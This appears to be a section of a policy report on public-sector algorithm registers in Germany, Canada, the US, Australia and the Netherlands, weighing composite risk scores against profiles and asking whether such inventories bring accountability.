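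Two design choices limit the template. Users choose one level of automation for the whole system, but ESDC's tool lets the department close some cases and sends others to an officer. "Unclear" also covers both facts that a department withheld and facts that nobody could find, although users can explain in a final question about gaps in disclosure. Nayyar and colleagues list human override procedures and performance for different population groups among their additions, but the published version has no separate question for either.

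*Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) audits two inventories in Germany. It turns an existing proposal for a national inventory into checklists and marks each item "Yes", "No", "Partially" or "No Access". "No Access" means that an outsider cannot check the item, for example because it concerns the database's internal security. These items do not count as failures, which is fairer than treating everything an outsider cannot see as absent.

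One of the two is MaKI, a federal marketplace of government AI projects. It has fields for data protection assessments, but they were empty for every system the researchers analysed. A comparison of forms alone would have credited MaKI with documenting these assessments. The other, Plattform Lernende Systeme, promotes AI research and industry and listed 1,305 projects. It did poorly on risk information, but its creators never meant it to hold public bodies to account, so the result reflects Germany's lack of a national inventory more than a fault in the platform.

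Peljto and colleagues show their results as pie charts that give every item the same weight. They warn that a missing logo therefore takes up as much space as a missing assessment of fundamental rights. Their five steps do not include a second, independent coding, which could help catch inconsistencies. For example, they count 115 active systems in MaKI and 205 at other stages, which makes 36% active, but they give the share as two-thirds in a footnote.

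### One Canadian project, two names

ESDC's tool is also a good test of comparison over time. The department first published a record of the project in June 2023, under the name "Reducing Employment Insurance Backlog". The page now carries a notice that the model had helped complete over 40,000 claims, that the page will no longer be updated and that the project continues under a new name (*Reducing Employment Insurance Backlog* (2023)). The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* dates the record for the new name, "Employment Insurance Machine Learning Workload", to April 2024.

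The department's list of tools in current use, *How we use advanced analytics, automation and other technologies to improve services*, contains nine names, but two of them are the old and new names of this project. Anyone counting tools from that list would probably count the project twice.

A stable identifier would prevent this. Canada's AI Register gives each system one, as Scassa notes. It is harder to decide when a changed system becomes a new one. A register could sensibly keep the identifier as long as the system serves the same decision, and add a version number whenever the model changes. ESDC might switch its tool from a random forest to another method, and promises to update the tool's page if it does (*Algorithmic Impact Assessment*). According to its impact assessment, ESDC already records which version of the system it used for each decision, so it has the information this rule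 would require.

The two impact assessments show what can go wrong without careful dating.

| | Earlier assessment | Current assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire version | 0.9.1 | 0.10.0 |
| Impact score | 27 | 30 |
| Impact level | 2 | 1 |
| Role | Replaces a human decision | Partial automation that supports an officer |
| Intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation? | Yes | No |
| Peer review and public notice | Required | Not required |
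| Typical loss from a wrongly closed claim | $300 (median) or $900 (average) | Not given |

The score rose while the level fell, which is possible because the questionnaire changed between the two assessments. The newer version has 52 numbered questions about impact instead of 35, so a score of 30 presumably represents a smaller share of the maximum. A chart of the levels would suggest that the tool had become less risky, and a chart of the scores would suggest the opposite, but neither would be evidence that the tool had changed.

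The "role" row has the same problem. In the older form, the department answered "no" when asked whether the system would only assist a decision-maker. The newer form replaced that question with a choice between types of automation. But both assessments describe the same process, in which the department closes the cases that the model predicts will stay the same, so the change in the form alone is not evidence that officers have resumed making the decision. The tool may have gained safeguards, since only the current assessment mentions random spot checks.

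Only the earlier assessment estimates how much a claimant loses from a mistake. If ESDC had overwritten that file, readers would no longer have this estimate.

### Changes in an official inventory

Matching entries is much harder across a whole government. Some American agencies don't give their use cases identifiers. Brookings matched entries by agency and name, and could not track 144 of the 351 uses flagged in 2024.

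Dated snapshots help readers see when a description changed. A reader with only the July 2026 version of the DHS inventory would miss substantial changes from the January version.

| Change in July | Example | What the July version shows by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Lower label | CBP's identity app for travellers | A tool without safeguard answers |
| Earlier stage | ICE's licence plate reader | A pilot |
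| New start date | ICE's translation tool | A tool in use since June 2025 |
| Retired | ICE's résumé-screening tool | A tool that ICE no longer uses |
| Deleted | TSA's "AskTSA" assistant | Nothing |

Marking an entry as retired preserves a record of the system that deleting the entry would remove. FedScoop reports that DHS retired four use cases, including the résumé-screening tool, which ICE had first deployed that January. A rejected applicant can still find out that the tool existed. DHS deleted the entry for AskTSA, which had sorted passengers' questions and summarised their concerns for staff since December 2024. It gave no reason, so readers cannot tell whether TSA stopped using the tool, renamed it or decided that it did not belong in the inventory. An inventory should keep such entries and mark them "removed", with a date and an explanation.

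The résumé tool also shows the limits of yearly inventories, since it lasted only about six months. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that other agencies could learn from DHS's mid-year revision, because the public should not have to wait a year to hear about important changes.

Researchers have to distinguish changes in what an agency does from corrections to its entries and changes in reporting. ICE changed what it does when it retired the résumé tool, while the new start date for the translation tool corrected the description of something ICE was already doing. NASA's jump in 2025 came mainly from changes in reporting. A simple count of altered entries would mix these together.

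The German proposal that Peljto and colleagues used calls for *bitemporal* records, which store both the date each fact became true and the date the inventory recorded it. For the translation tool, these dates would be June 2025 and July 2026. A single entry would then show the gap of about a year, without anyone needing to find an old copy. Peljto and colleagues could not tell whether either of the German inventories keeps such a history.

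### Tracking Australian statements

Outsiders can keep a record of how agencies' disclosures change. The *APS AI Tracker*, a project at the Australian National University's School of Cybernetics, collects federal agencies' AI transparency statements daily and saves every change. Each agency publishes its statement on its own website and can overwrite it at any time, so earlier wording could disappear without an archive.

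The tracker follows 126 agencies, of which 112 have a statement, 11 are exempt and three have yet to publish one, according to *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI*. Ben Swift started it on 11 November 2025, during the launch of a government AI plan, and it had since recorded 436 changes. Agencies had been publishing statements since February, so the first nine months are missing. *Reading the data* explains that agencies borrowed wording from one another during those months, so the first agency recorded using a phrase may not have written it.

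The number of changes to a statement is a poor guide to an institution's use of AI. The Museum of Australian Democracy has changed its statement the most, with 31 changes, but a large department could adopt a major new system and report it in a single change.

Comparing versions of a single statement is more useful. In February 2026, the Department of Social Services expanded its statement and wrote that its AI use did not include activities that significantly affect individuals. In September it disclosed a tool that produces machine-readable text from handwritten or scanned applications to the National Redress Scheme, which compensates survivors of institutional child sexual abuse (*Department of Social Services*). Staff must check the text against the original before any decision. That check may make the two statements compatible, but a reader who has both versions can ask the department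 how it decides which activities significantly affect individuals.

The tracker's dates may also differ from the dates on which statements changed. The Department of Home Affairs dates its latest statement March 2026, but the tracker first recorded the change on 28 August (*Department of Home Affairs*). The department may have published the text months after writing it, or the tracker may have kept checking the old PDF after the department moved its statement to a web page. A researcher should record both dates and avoid stating that the policy changed in either month.

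An AI model writes the tracker's summaries of what changed, and these can be wrong or at least confusing. According to the summary of the Social Services statement for July, the department removed a commitment to set performance indicators for every AI use case, but the same page still lists that commitment as current. The tracker links each summary to the text that changed, so readers can check it before concluding that the department dropped the commitment.

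## Composite scores: the arguments for and against

An auditor who can examine twenty systems a year has to choose which twenty, and a set of profiles does not rank them. A *composite score* weights several answers about a system and combines them into one number or grade, which the auditor can use to rank systems. International organisations have long used such scores to rank countries on innovation or competitiveness, but it is much less clear that one number can express how lawful or safe an automated decision system is.

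### From answers to a number

The standard guide to the method is OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the organisation wrote with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It has ten steps, from defining the concept to presenting the results. Three of them, which involve four tasks, produce the number:

1. Choose the indicators, such as how thoroughly an agency tested a system and how easily people can appeal.
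2. Put them on one scale. A common formula is (*x* − minimum) / (maximum − minimum), which gives the worst system 0 and the best 1.
3. Give each indicator a weight, with all the weights adding up to 1.
4. Multiply each indicator by its weight and add the results.

Suppose a fraud model, A, gets 90 out of 100 for testing and 40 for appeals. If testing counts for 60% and appeals for 40%, its composite score is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 40 = 70.

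Every step in building a composite score involves choices that are not visible in the final number. To score a multiple-choice question about appeals, a researcher might give 0 for "no", 50 for "in progress" and 100 for "yes". This gives an unfinished appeal process half the credit of a working one, although a person who needs to appeal today cannot use it. Indicators can also overlap. If a form asks whether an appeal route exists and also who handles appeals, most entries will have answers to both questions or neither, so the score will count appeals twice.

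### The case for scores

Scores are most useful for setting priorities. The United States has 445 high-impact use cases, and the template by Nayyar and colleagues has 50 questions, so full profiles would contain 22,250 answers. An auditor who sorted the systems by even a rough score would probably find more problems than one who worked through them alphabetically. Mistakes would do fairly little harm, because an auditor who picks a sound system loses only some time.

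A minister or journalist can read a score in seconds, and a ranking puts pressure on the department that comes last, because a headline about its rank is harder to ignore than an empty field in a spreadsheet. The OECD lists both advantages, along with the ability to follow progress over time, but recommends treating composite indicators as a way to start a discussion.

Another argument for composite scores is that a published formula lets others see, and object to, the judgements about how much each answer matters. People who read a profile still have to make these judgements, and they usually do so without telling anyone.

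### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, Canada uses a questionnaire score to decide how many safeguards a system needs. The current questionnaire, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
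| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 100% |

Another 41 questions cover mitigation, meaning consultations and safeguards such as audit trails, and are worth up to 77 points. If *R* is the risk score and *M* the mitigation score, the final score is:

- *R*, if *M* is below 80% of the maximum
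- 0.85 × *R*, if *M* is 80% of the maximum or more (at least 62 points)

The final score as a percentage of 169 determines the impact level, which determines some of the department's duties. The government amended the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The duties below appear in both the directive's 2023 text and a draft of the amendments, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The adopted wording may differ in places.

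| Level | Score | Outside experts who review the system | Who can make the final decision | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little to no impact | 0–25% | None | The system | See below |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | At least one | The system | See below |
| III: high | 51–75% | At least one | A person | The department's deputy head |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | At least two | A person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

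The 2023 text required no specific approval for Levels I and II, while the draft called for approval by the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme. The draft also extended public notice to Level I. Whatever the score, a department must consult its lawyers, test and monitor the system's results, and offer people any available way to challenge a decision.

The unemployment insurance tool described earlier shows how much can depend on a few points. Employment and Social Development Canada gave it 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points. An older edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* lists the maximums in the 2024 questionnaire as 126 and 46. If the department used that version, the tool's risk score was 24%, and its mitigation score of 63% was too low to earn a discount. Three more risk points would have raised the risk score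 to 26% and put the tool in Level II, which requires review by an outside expert. Any system of levels has borderline cases, but people should not read much into the difference between 24% and 26%.

### The objections as an argument

Critics of composite scores make several objections, which together form an argument against using inventory entries to score legality or safety:

1. A system that breaks the law is unlawful however well it does on everything else.
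2. Weights are value judgements, and different reasonable weights can reverse a ranking.
3. Many answers are missing, so whoever calculates the score has to guess them or leave them out.
4. Entries contain what public bodies claim about their systems, which may differ from how the systems perform.
5. Officials whose systems receive scores have a reason to write answers that raise them.
6. A single score calculated from entries is therefore an unreliable measure of legality or safety.

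### Legality does not average

If a composite score gives equal weight to legal basis, testing, data quality, explanations and appeals, a benefits model with no legal basis can still score 80 out of 100 by earning full marks on the other four. But a court would not accept an excellent appeal route as a substitute for a legal basis.

The OECD uses the term *compensability* for the extent to which a surplus in one dimension can offset a deficit in another. Multiplying the indicators instead of adding them reduces it. The benefits model would then score zero, because its legal basis scored zero. But if an assessor gave the legal basis 10 points for a vague clause in an old statute, the model would still score 63.

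The objection is therefore sound for legal requirements, which a system either meets or fails, but it is much weaker for matters of degree. For example, a department might reasonably accept a slightly less accurate model if its decisions are far easier to explain.

Canada avoids the worst version of the problem because its score does not certify that a system is lawful. The questionnaire includes a question on whether a project needs new legal authority, and the duty to consult lawyers applies at every level. The directive is also an administrative instrument, and Mabkhout argues in the law journal *Lex Electronica* that such directives are not truly legally binding.

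But the Canadian formula allows other trade-offs. A system with 90 risk points scores 53%, which is Level III. If the department earns 62 mitigation points, the score falls to 45%, which is Level II, and a person no longer has to make the final decision. The department could earn those points without consulting anyone, because safeguards alone are worth up to 67. A system with the maximum for both impact and decision and no other risk points would score 36%, also Level II. That combination is unlikely, since a system with such severe effects would probably use sensitive data too. A rule that put any system with a very high impact score in at least Level III would prevent this.

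### Weights as value judgements

A second fictional fraud model, B, has weaker testing than model A but a better appeal route. Which model ranks higher depends on the weights given to testing and appeals.

| | Testing | Appeals | Score with weights 60/40 | Score with weights 40/60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 40 | **70** | 60 |
| Model B | 60 | 75 | 66 | **69** |

Model A leads Model B only if testing counts for more than about 54% of the score. Someone who expects appeals to catch most errors will favour B, while someone who knows that few claimants appeal will favour A.

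The method of combining the indicators also affects the result. If the researcher keeps the 60/40 weights but multiplies the indicators (90^0.6 × 40^0.4 for A), B leads by 65.6 to 65.1.

The OECD accepts that "weights are essentially value judgements" whichever method people use to choose them. This applies even to equal weights. If a form has five questions about data and one about appeals, weighting every question equally makes data five times as important as appeals. The weights in the Canadian assessment have also changed between the 2024 version and the current one, with the project area falling from 21% to 13% of the risk points and the system area rising from zero to 10%. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the officials in charge call the assessment a work in progress.

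Still, governments make value judgements all the time, and a weight is at least visible. The OECD describes ways to choose weights more openly, such as giving each member of a panel a fixed number of points to divide among the indicators, which works for up to about a dozen indicators. It also recommends recalculating the score with different weights and methods to see whether the ranking holds. If one system comes last under every plausible set of weights, the objection hardly matters. The ranking of models A and B does depend on the weights, so the researcher should report that neither is clearly better.

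### Scoring an unknown answer

Now suppose model A's department leaves the appeals question blank. The true answer would have scored 40, but the researcher doesn't know that. The weights are still 60/40, and the other systems in the inventory average 55 for appeals.

| Treatment of the blank | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer, if known | 70 | 66 | A |
| Score it as zero | 54 | 66 | B |
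| Score it as average | 76 | 66 | A |
| Leave it out and use testing alone | 90 | 66 | A |

Leaving the question out raises A's score by 20 points, which rewards the department for not answering. Scoring the blank as zero removes that reward but treats a department that lawfully withheld an answer like one with no appeal process. Filling in the average assumes that the missing answers would resemble the others, which is doubtful if officials skip questions that would embarrass them. The OECD notes that no statistical test can detect this pattern and quotes the statisticians Dempster and Rubin, who called filling in missing values "both seductive and dangerous".

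It would be more honest to report a range. Model A scores between 54 and 94, depending on the missing answer, and would score higher than B if that answer were worth more than 30 points. The researcher could then see that asking the department about appeals would probably settle the ranking.

Canada's rule for unknown answers is hard to defend. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is cautious for safeguards, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but it can understate risks. Suppose a system should score 100 risk points, or 59%, but 20 of them depend on facts about the data that only the supplier knows. The department would record 80 points, or 47%, and the system would drop from Level III to Level II. Choosing the highest-risk option instead would give departments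 a reason to find out the answer. It might overstate the risk early in a project, when many facts are unsettled, but departments have to repeat the assessment before the system goes into use.

Researchers who score systems from public inventories would have to guess far more. In a report of recommendations for the Global Partnership on AI, Arriagada and Garrido (2024) cite an earlier study's finding that most inventories do not disclose enough information to evaluate the systems they list. A score for one of those systems would mostly reflect the rule researchers used for handling missing information.

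### Claims and incentives

The objection that inventory entries contain only claims applies to profiles as much as to scores. If a department wrongly states that officers check every case, both will be wrong. But a profile can include "according to the department" beside the answer, and a reader can compare it with other evidence. A reader cannot tell from a score of 70 which points came from an audit and which from an official's assurance.

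Peer review is a partial remedy in Canada. In the 2024 draft, the experts would review the impact assessment and its supporting documents as well as the system. But peer review begins at Level II, so a department that understates the risks enough to reach Level I avoids the check that might have caught the error. The Government of Canada's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* covers monitoring of departments' compliance with the directive. The draft would have required departments, before using a system, to send the Secretariat a summary of how it meets the requirements. That would apply to Level I systems too, though the department would still write the summary.

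A score that has consequences also changes how officials fill in the form. A Canadian team with 60 mitigation points on a borderline system has a strong incentive to gain two more. This can help the public if the team adds an audit trail it would otherwise have skipped, and harm it if the team merely describes an existing one more generously. The incentive does not show that any department has exaggerated. Readers cannot distinguish the two responses from the score alone, but checking a random sample of assessments at every level would help.

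Overall, the argument succeeds against a score presented as a measure of legality or safety, but it is weaker against a score used only to set priorities, provided that the lowest-scoring systems still face some checks.

### Alternatives to a single score

Side-by-side profiles preserve the most information. Readers can see that model A has better testing and model B has a better appeal route, then decide which matters more for their purpose. But comparing profiles takes time, and readers may rely on whichever difference is easiest to notice.

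Minimum conditions suit legal requirements better. A government could refuse to use any system that lacks a legal basis, tests before deployment or a working appeal route, whatever its other strengths. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), a consumer group's paper on the rights assessments in the EU's AI Act, calls for authorities always to be able to halt or refuse deployment when a system crosses a red line or its users cannot justify the effect on rights as proportionate. ECNL (2023) applies the idea to the assessment process, with detailed questions that represent minimum requirements for public bodies and their suppliers.

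Conditions also require value judgements, because someone has to choose them and decide how good an appeal route must be. A long list can be hard to meet. A system with a 90% chance of meeting each of ten unrelated conditions has only a 35% chance of meeting them all. Because a system that barely passes is treated the same as an excellent one, an auditor can't use the conditions to decide which of the passing systems to examine first.

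AlgorithmWatch (2021) proposes a two-stage procedure that could help set priorities. Public authorities first answer questions to determine whether a system needs further scrutiny. If it does, they write a comprehensive transparency report. The first stage sorts systems without rating their overall quality.

Systems can also be ranked without weights. One system then ranks above another only if it is at least as good on every question and better on at least one. A third fraud model with 95 for testing and 80 for appeals would rank above both A and B, regardless of how important testing is relative to appeals. A and B would stay unranked relative to each other because each scores higher on one question.

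But as the number of questions grows, most pairs end up like A and B, with neither system ranking above the other. Suppose every question has a yes-or-no answer, both answers are equally likely, and the answers are unrelated. The chance that one of two systems ranks above the other is then 2 × (0.75ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ), where *n* is the number of questions.

| Questions | Pairs that can be ranked |
|---|---|
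| 2 | 63% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 20 | 0.6% |

A careful department tends to do well on several questions at once, so in practice more pairs of systems could probably be ranked than if the answers were unrelated. Missing answers would reduce that number. A partial ranking works best with a handful of important questions, and even then it may only identify a few systems that are clearly worse than others.

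The OECD describes a compromise, the *non-compensatory multi-criteria approach*. It records which system does better on each question, but not by how much, and then picks the overall ranking that best fits those comparisons, so a large lead in testing can't outweigh several small deficits elsewhere. The method still needs weights, and the calculation grows quickly as systems are added, since just ten can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways.

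### Scoring the entry instead of the system

A score can also measure how complete an entry is. An entry with answers to 14 of 16 required questions would score 88%, whether or not the answers describe a good system. A department that admits it never tested a model would get full credit for that answer.

Scoring only the completeness of an entry avoids several of the objections. Nobody has to guess a missing answer, because the score measures the blanks themselves. The score does not measure legality, and anyone can verify it by reading the entry. Officials who run an inventory can also use it to identify incomplete entries and send them back.

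Weighting is still a problem. An entry that omits only the appeal route scores 94%, while one that omits the supplier's company number and a technical detail scores 88%, although most people affected by the system would prefer the second entry. Vague text and a doubtful "not applicable" can also count as answers. Incentives are still a problem too. For example, the empty safeguard fields for ICE's licence plate reader stopped counting as gaps once ICE moved it back to a pilot.

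Readers may mistake a score of "94% complete" for "94% safe". A plain count with the gaps named, such as "15 of 16 required answers; appeal route missing", is harder to misread and shows the department what to fix.

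## Who uses inventories and whether they bring accountability

A department that knows which answers are missing from an entry still needs a reason to supply them. The usual reason is that outsiders will use the inventory to hold the government to account. On the website of the Netherlands' national Algorithm Register, the government explains that openness about algorithms lets citizens, organisations and the media check whether it follows the law. That claim depends on a chain of five events:

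1. A public body publishes an entry.
2. Someone outside the public body reads it.
3. The reader can judge from it whether the system is acceptable.
4. The reader can take a complaint to a forum with the power to act, such as a court, a regulator or a parliamentary committee.
5. Something changes, for instance because the public body fixes the system or stops using it.

The first link is easy to measure, but much less is known about the other four. According to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026), the Dutch inventory had 1,450 entries in June 2026, 40% more than eleven months earlier, and 513 organisations had joined it.

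### Who reads the entries

Arriagada and Garrido's 2024 case studies for the Global Partnership on AI provide some of the most direct evidence on who reads inventories. The studies were part of the same project as Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena's count of inventories. They covered the university inventory in Chile, which had 101 entries at the time, the European Commission's Public Sector Tech Watch, which had 1,666, and the British inventory, which had nine. About a fifth of the European entries covered other technologies, such as blockchain.

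The study reports nine interviews, but its list of interviewees has ten people. Everyone listed helped to run an inventory, supplied information to one or did research at a university. Only two were independent researchers who had used an inventory, one in Chile and one in the EU. For Britain, the list has two members of the team that runs the inventory and two people who supplied information to it, but no outside reader. The full list includes no journalists, and nobody was interviewed as a person affected by a system.

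The interviews suggest that officials use inventories to find ideas, academics to find cases to study, journalists to find information about particular tools, and lecturers to find teaching examples. One Chilean researcher browsed the inventory by policy area to choose case studies. Someone at a hospital wanted to build a system like one she had seen, and ended up meeting the university team that had helped another hospital create it.

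Most of these uses have little to do with accountability. The European team said that algorithmic transparency was not one of its goals. Arriagada and Garrido report that journalists have used the Chilean inventory to investigate automated decisions, but do not name an article.

None of the three teams measured its inventory's effects. The Chilean team checked its visitor statistics about twice a year and found that most visits followed press appearances. The British team had no access to visitor statistics. Its main source of feedback was the box on every government web page where visitors can say whether the page is useful.

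Few people seem to know that inventories exist. In the Netherlands, 9% of people had heard of the national one in 2023, according to the technology magazine Computable. The accounting firm KPMG's *Algoritme Vertrouwensmonitor 2024* (2025) reports that awareness had grown since then but was still low. An inventory can still be useful when few people know about it, because one journalist with a large audience can matter more than thousands of casual visitors. A member of the British team made a similar argument, saying that people in an earlier public study had liked knowing the information was available, even if they would not read it, because they expected experts to read it and raise the alarm. That reassurance is justified only if some experts do so.

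### What it takes to keep an inventory going

Arriagada and Garrido report that each inventory had a team of roughly four to six people, who collected and updated the information by hand. They give no budgets, so an inventory's cost per entry or per reader cannot be calculated from their study.

The Chilean team paid for its inventory mainly with income from training and consulting, and had to find new money every year. Its editorial committee was unpaid, and the research assistants who gathered most of the information usually left after three to six months. The assistants recorded information inconsistently, so the team later had to correct entries that wrongly labelled algorithms as AI.

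In Britain, a public body usually took weeks, and possibly months, to prepare an entry, because several people had to supply information and senior officials had to approve it. The government's estimate of three to five hours covers only the writing.

Poorly maintained inventories can mislead readers. A researcher who used the European inventory tried to study a system at Italy's anti-corruption authority, then found it had never got past the pilot stage. The researcher only lost some time, but a campaigner who made the same mistake in public could lose credibility.

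### Whether readers can judge a system

Nieuwenhuizen (2025) interviewed 27 people and analysed 33 policy documents for *Algorithm Registers*, a study of Dutch inventories. The interviewees came from public bodies that publish entries and from the oversight authorities and watchdog groups that are supposed to use them. Earlier in the research, Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet (2023) interviewed 20 people, 14 of them from authorities and watchdogs. Because the research includes these intended users, it is better evidence on accountability than the three case studies, though it covers only one country.

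The authorities and watchdogs did not find the inventories useful. Nieuwenhuizen also found that public bodies were selective about what they disclosed. Someone who has just lost a benefit is unlikely to get more from an entry than these specialists did.

One reason is that different readers need different information. Rotterdam's inventory, for example, has an entry for Avola, a tool that applies written welfare rules to help caseworkers assess eligibility. An applicant would want to know which rule led to a refusal and whether the caseworker could depart from it, while a programmer would want to see how the rules became code. According to the workshop paper *The map is not the territory* (2025), auditors and researchers found Rotterdam's inventory both too technical and not technical enough, and the city's Court of Auditors concluded that the inventory's intended audience was unclear.

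The paper proposes using an inventory as a gateway, with short entries that direct each kind of reader to more detailed information elsewhere. Officials would then not have to fit everything into one form. This works only if the detailed documents exist and readers are allowed to see them. The paper describes workshops planned to study the idea and does not report results from them.

Users of the Dutch national inventory had more basic requests. *Rapportage Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister*, a study of the inventory's audience, lists the improvements they wanted, starting with fewer empty and badly completed fields, then easier browsing and better search. Some also wanted to search by postcode, which would suit residents, or to see the code, which would suit programmers.

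### Forums and consequences

Someone who finds a problem through an inventory needs somewhere to report it. In early 2024, only a few regulators in the Netherlands were receiving complaints from citizens about algorithms, according to *AI and Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands winter 2023 2024* (2024) by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the country's data protection authority. The authority suggested that a lack of transparency might be one reason. If so, better inventories should lead to more complaints. Regulators could test this by asking people who complain how they learned about the system.

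More complaints would help only if the forums could handle them. The authority's next report, *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024), describes limited capacity and expertise among municipal councils, auditors, the ombudsman and the media. A councillor who correctly suspects that a welfare model is unfair may still be unable to question the official who defends it.

Journalists use official entries. FedScoop compared two versions of the DHS inventory and found that answers about safeguards had been deleted and a translation tool's start date had changed. Such reporting would have been much harder without the inventory, but it doesn't show whether the publicity changed how immigration officers treat people.

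Clear cases of an entry leading to a lawsuit or a parliamentary inquiry are hard to find. More often, the lawsuit comes first, as with the litigation that produced records suggesting ICE had more AI tools than its inventory listed. Parliaments also tend to ask about the inventory itself. The Dutch House of Representatives passed a motion asking every ministry for a plan to register its high-impact algorithms, as a letter from the infrastructure ministry explains (Minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2025)). This could lead to more systems being registered, but it isn't a case of a member finding a harmful system in an entry and getting it changed.

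Chile is the best example of an inventory contributing to a wider change. In 2021 the university team and the country's Transparency Council used information requests to collect data on 90 automated systems, and found that public information existed for only 11. The council then wrote transparency recommendations for public bodies and published them in August 2024. Arriagada and Garrido call the inventory essential support for this work. However, the recommendations are voluntary. The main evidence also came from the information requests, which gave the team far better data than it could otherwise have afforded.

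The Chilean team sees its inventory as a starting point, because someone who learns that a system exists can then request more information about it or challenge a decision. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated Decision-Making Systems in the Public Sector* similarly calls transparency necessary "though not yet sufficient". The organisation wants affordable remedies, independent centres of expertise and access to data for researchers, as well as mandatory inventories.

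### Floridi against Cath and Jansen

The argument over how much to expect from inventories began within weeks of the launch of the first two, in Amsterdam and Helsinki. *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service* (2020), by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, welcomed them when they had eight entries between them. Floridi liked that they presented AI as an ordinary public utility, useful for things like parking and maintenance reports, rather than as science fiction. He also thought other cities could copy the idea and learn from one another which systems worked.

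His boldest claim is that an inventory can work even if nobody reads it. "It does not matter whether anyone actually will check the registers", he wrote, because the possibility of being watched is enough to improve officials' conduct. An official might drop a plan for an intrusive camera system because a journalist could ask about it, even if no journalist ever does.

The reply came from Cath and Jansen (2021), in *Dutch Comfort*, two researchers who had done fieldwork in the Netherlands. Their argument has four main steps:

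1. The inventories are voluntary and mostly contain uncontroversial systems. They omit the most harmful uses, in welfare and law enforcement.
2. They also omit systems that other organisations run in the same city. Amsterdam listed its own camera project for monitoring crowds, but not the police's facial recognition trials in the same places.
3. Readers may therefore come away with a false sense of security, which Cath and Jansen call "ethics theater".
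4. Listing a system after the city has adopted it also avoids the question of whether the city should use AI for that purpose at all.

Cath and Jansen support their argument with two Dutch scandals. Campaigners won a court case against a secretive system for detecting welfare fraud, and in 2021 the government fell after the tax office, relying on automated systems, wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Cath and Jansen doubt that a voluntary inventory would have included the welfare fraud system. They also object to relying on the possibility of scrutiny, because scrutiny usually falls to "a small group of underfunded and overburdened experts".

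The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Floridi concedes that transparency may not be enough to build trust, that feedback needs "real teeth" and that residents should be involved before a city adopts a system. Cath and Jansen call the inventories a laudable first step and hope they succeed.

Some of the later evidence favours Floridi. The Dutch national inventory now includes facial recognition and predictive policing, as Scassa notes, and Rotterdam lists a welfare tool, although Cath and Jansen thought the most sensitive systems would probably never appear. Amsterdam had 69 entries in the national inventory in June 2026. Nieuwenhuizen also found that inventories may have a disciplining effect on public bodies, similar to what Floridi predicted. Having to complete an entry can prompt officials to review a system, identify its risks and check that safeguards are in place.

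But the effect is only potential, and Cath and Jansen warned about selective disclosure. Nieuwenhuizen concludes that the inventories are a meaningful box-ticking exercise for the organisations that fill them in, but not yet a meaningful tool for transparency. The discipline may also fade if officials publish entries for years and nobody asks a question, because they will have less reason to worry about being watched.

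The warning that inventories could give false reassurance is plausible but lacks direct evidence. An inventory that only 9% of people have heard of cannot have reassured much of the public. It might still reassure members of parliament, who could take a long list as proof that somebody has checked the systems on it.

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, recognises these weaknesses, and its report *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter* (2025) calls for making registration mandatory for government organisations. That would answer Cath and Jansen's first objection, at least in principle, but would do little about their fourth unless public bodies had to publish an entry before deciding to use the system.

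### Canada and "visibility without contestability"

Das and colleagues take up a similar criticism in their 2026 study of Canada's AI Register. They sorted the 409 entries by type of decision support and examined what departments wrote about bureaucratic processes and human discretion. They also treated missing information as a finding, noting, for example, whether an entry expressed any uncertainty about the system, for instance by calling it a pilot, or presented it as reliable.

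They found that departments had designed 86.3% of the systems (about 353) for government employees. The entries usually emphasise speed and efficiency. They rarely explain how staff learn to interpret a system's output or recognise its mistakes, and many mention no risk of error. The border agency's Fuzzy Search, which flags travellers and goods as high-risk, uses 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the inventory. Its entry has almost nothing on how officers review the flags, so readers cannot tell whether a flag is advisory or automatically leads to a search.

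The conclusion is that the inventory offers "visibility without contestability", meaning that people can see that a system exists but cannot learn enough to challenge what officials do with it. A traveller who is searched three times in a row might suspect Fuzzy Search, but its inventory entry would not help them find out whether the system was responsible or how to correct a false match.

The 86% figure is the share of systems used internally, whether or not they affect the public. Only staff operate the unemployment insurance tool described earlier, but it can help close a claimant's case. A translation tool for staff may affect nobody outside the office. The figure therefore doesn't show that the inventory is mostly harmless office software, or that it hides decisions about the public.

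The study also has no reliability score for its interpretive coding, so another team might not find the same omissions. Das and colleagues say that entries rarely mention training or discretion, but they do not count how many do, which makes the claim hard to check. They acknowledge that they could not observe how staff use the systems. They also did not interview readers of the inventory, so their warning that it could erode public trust is a prediction.

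The most obvious defence of the inventory is that the government published a rough first version for consultation and can still add fields. This is a good defence of the officials' intentions, but not of the form, because whoever designed it chose to request the vendor's name but not the route of appeal.

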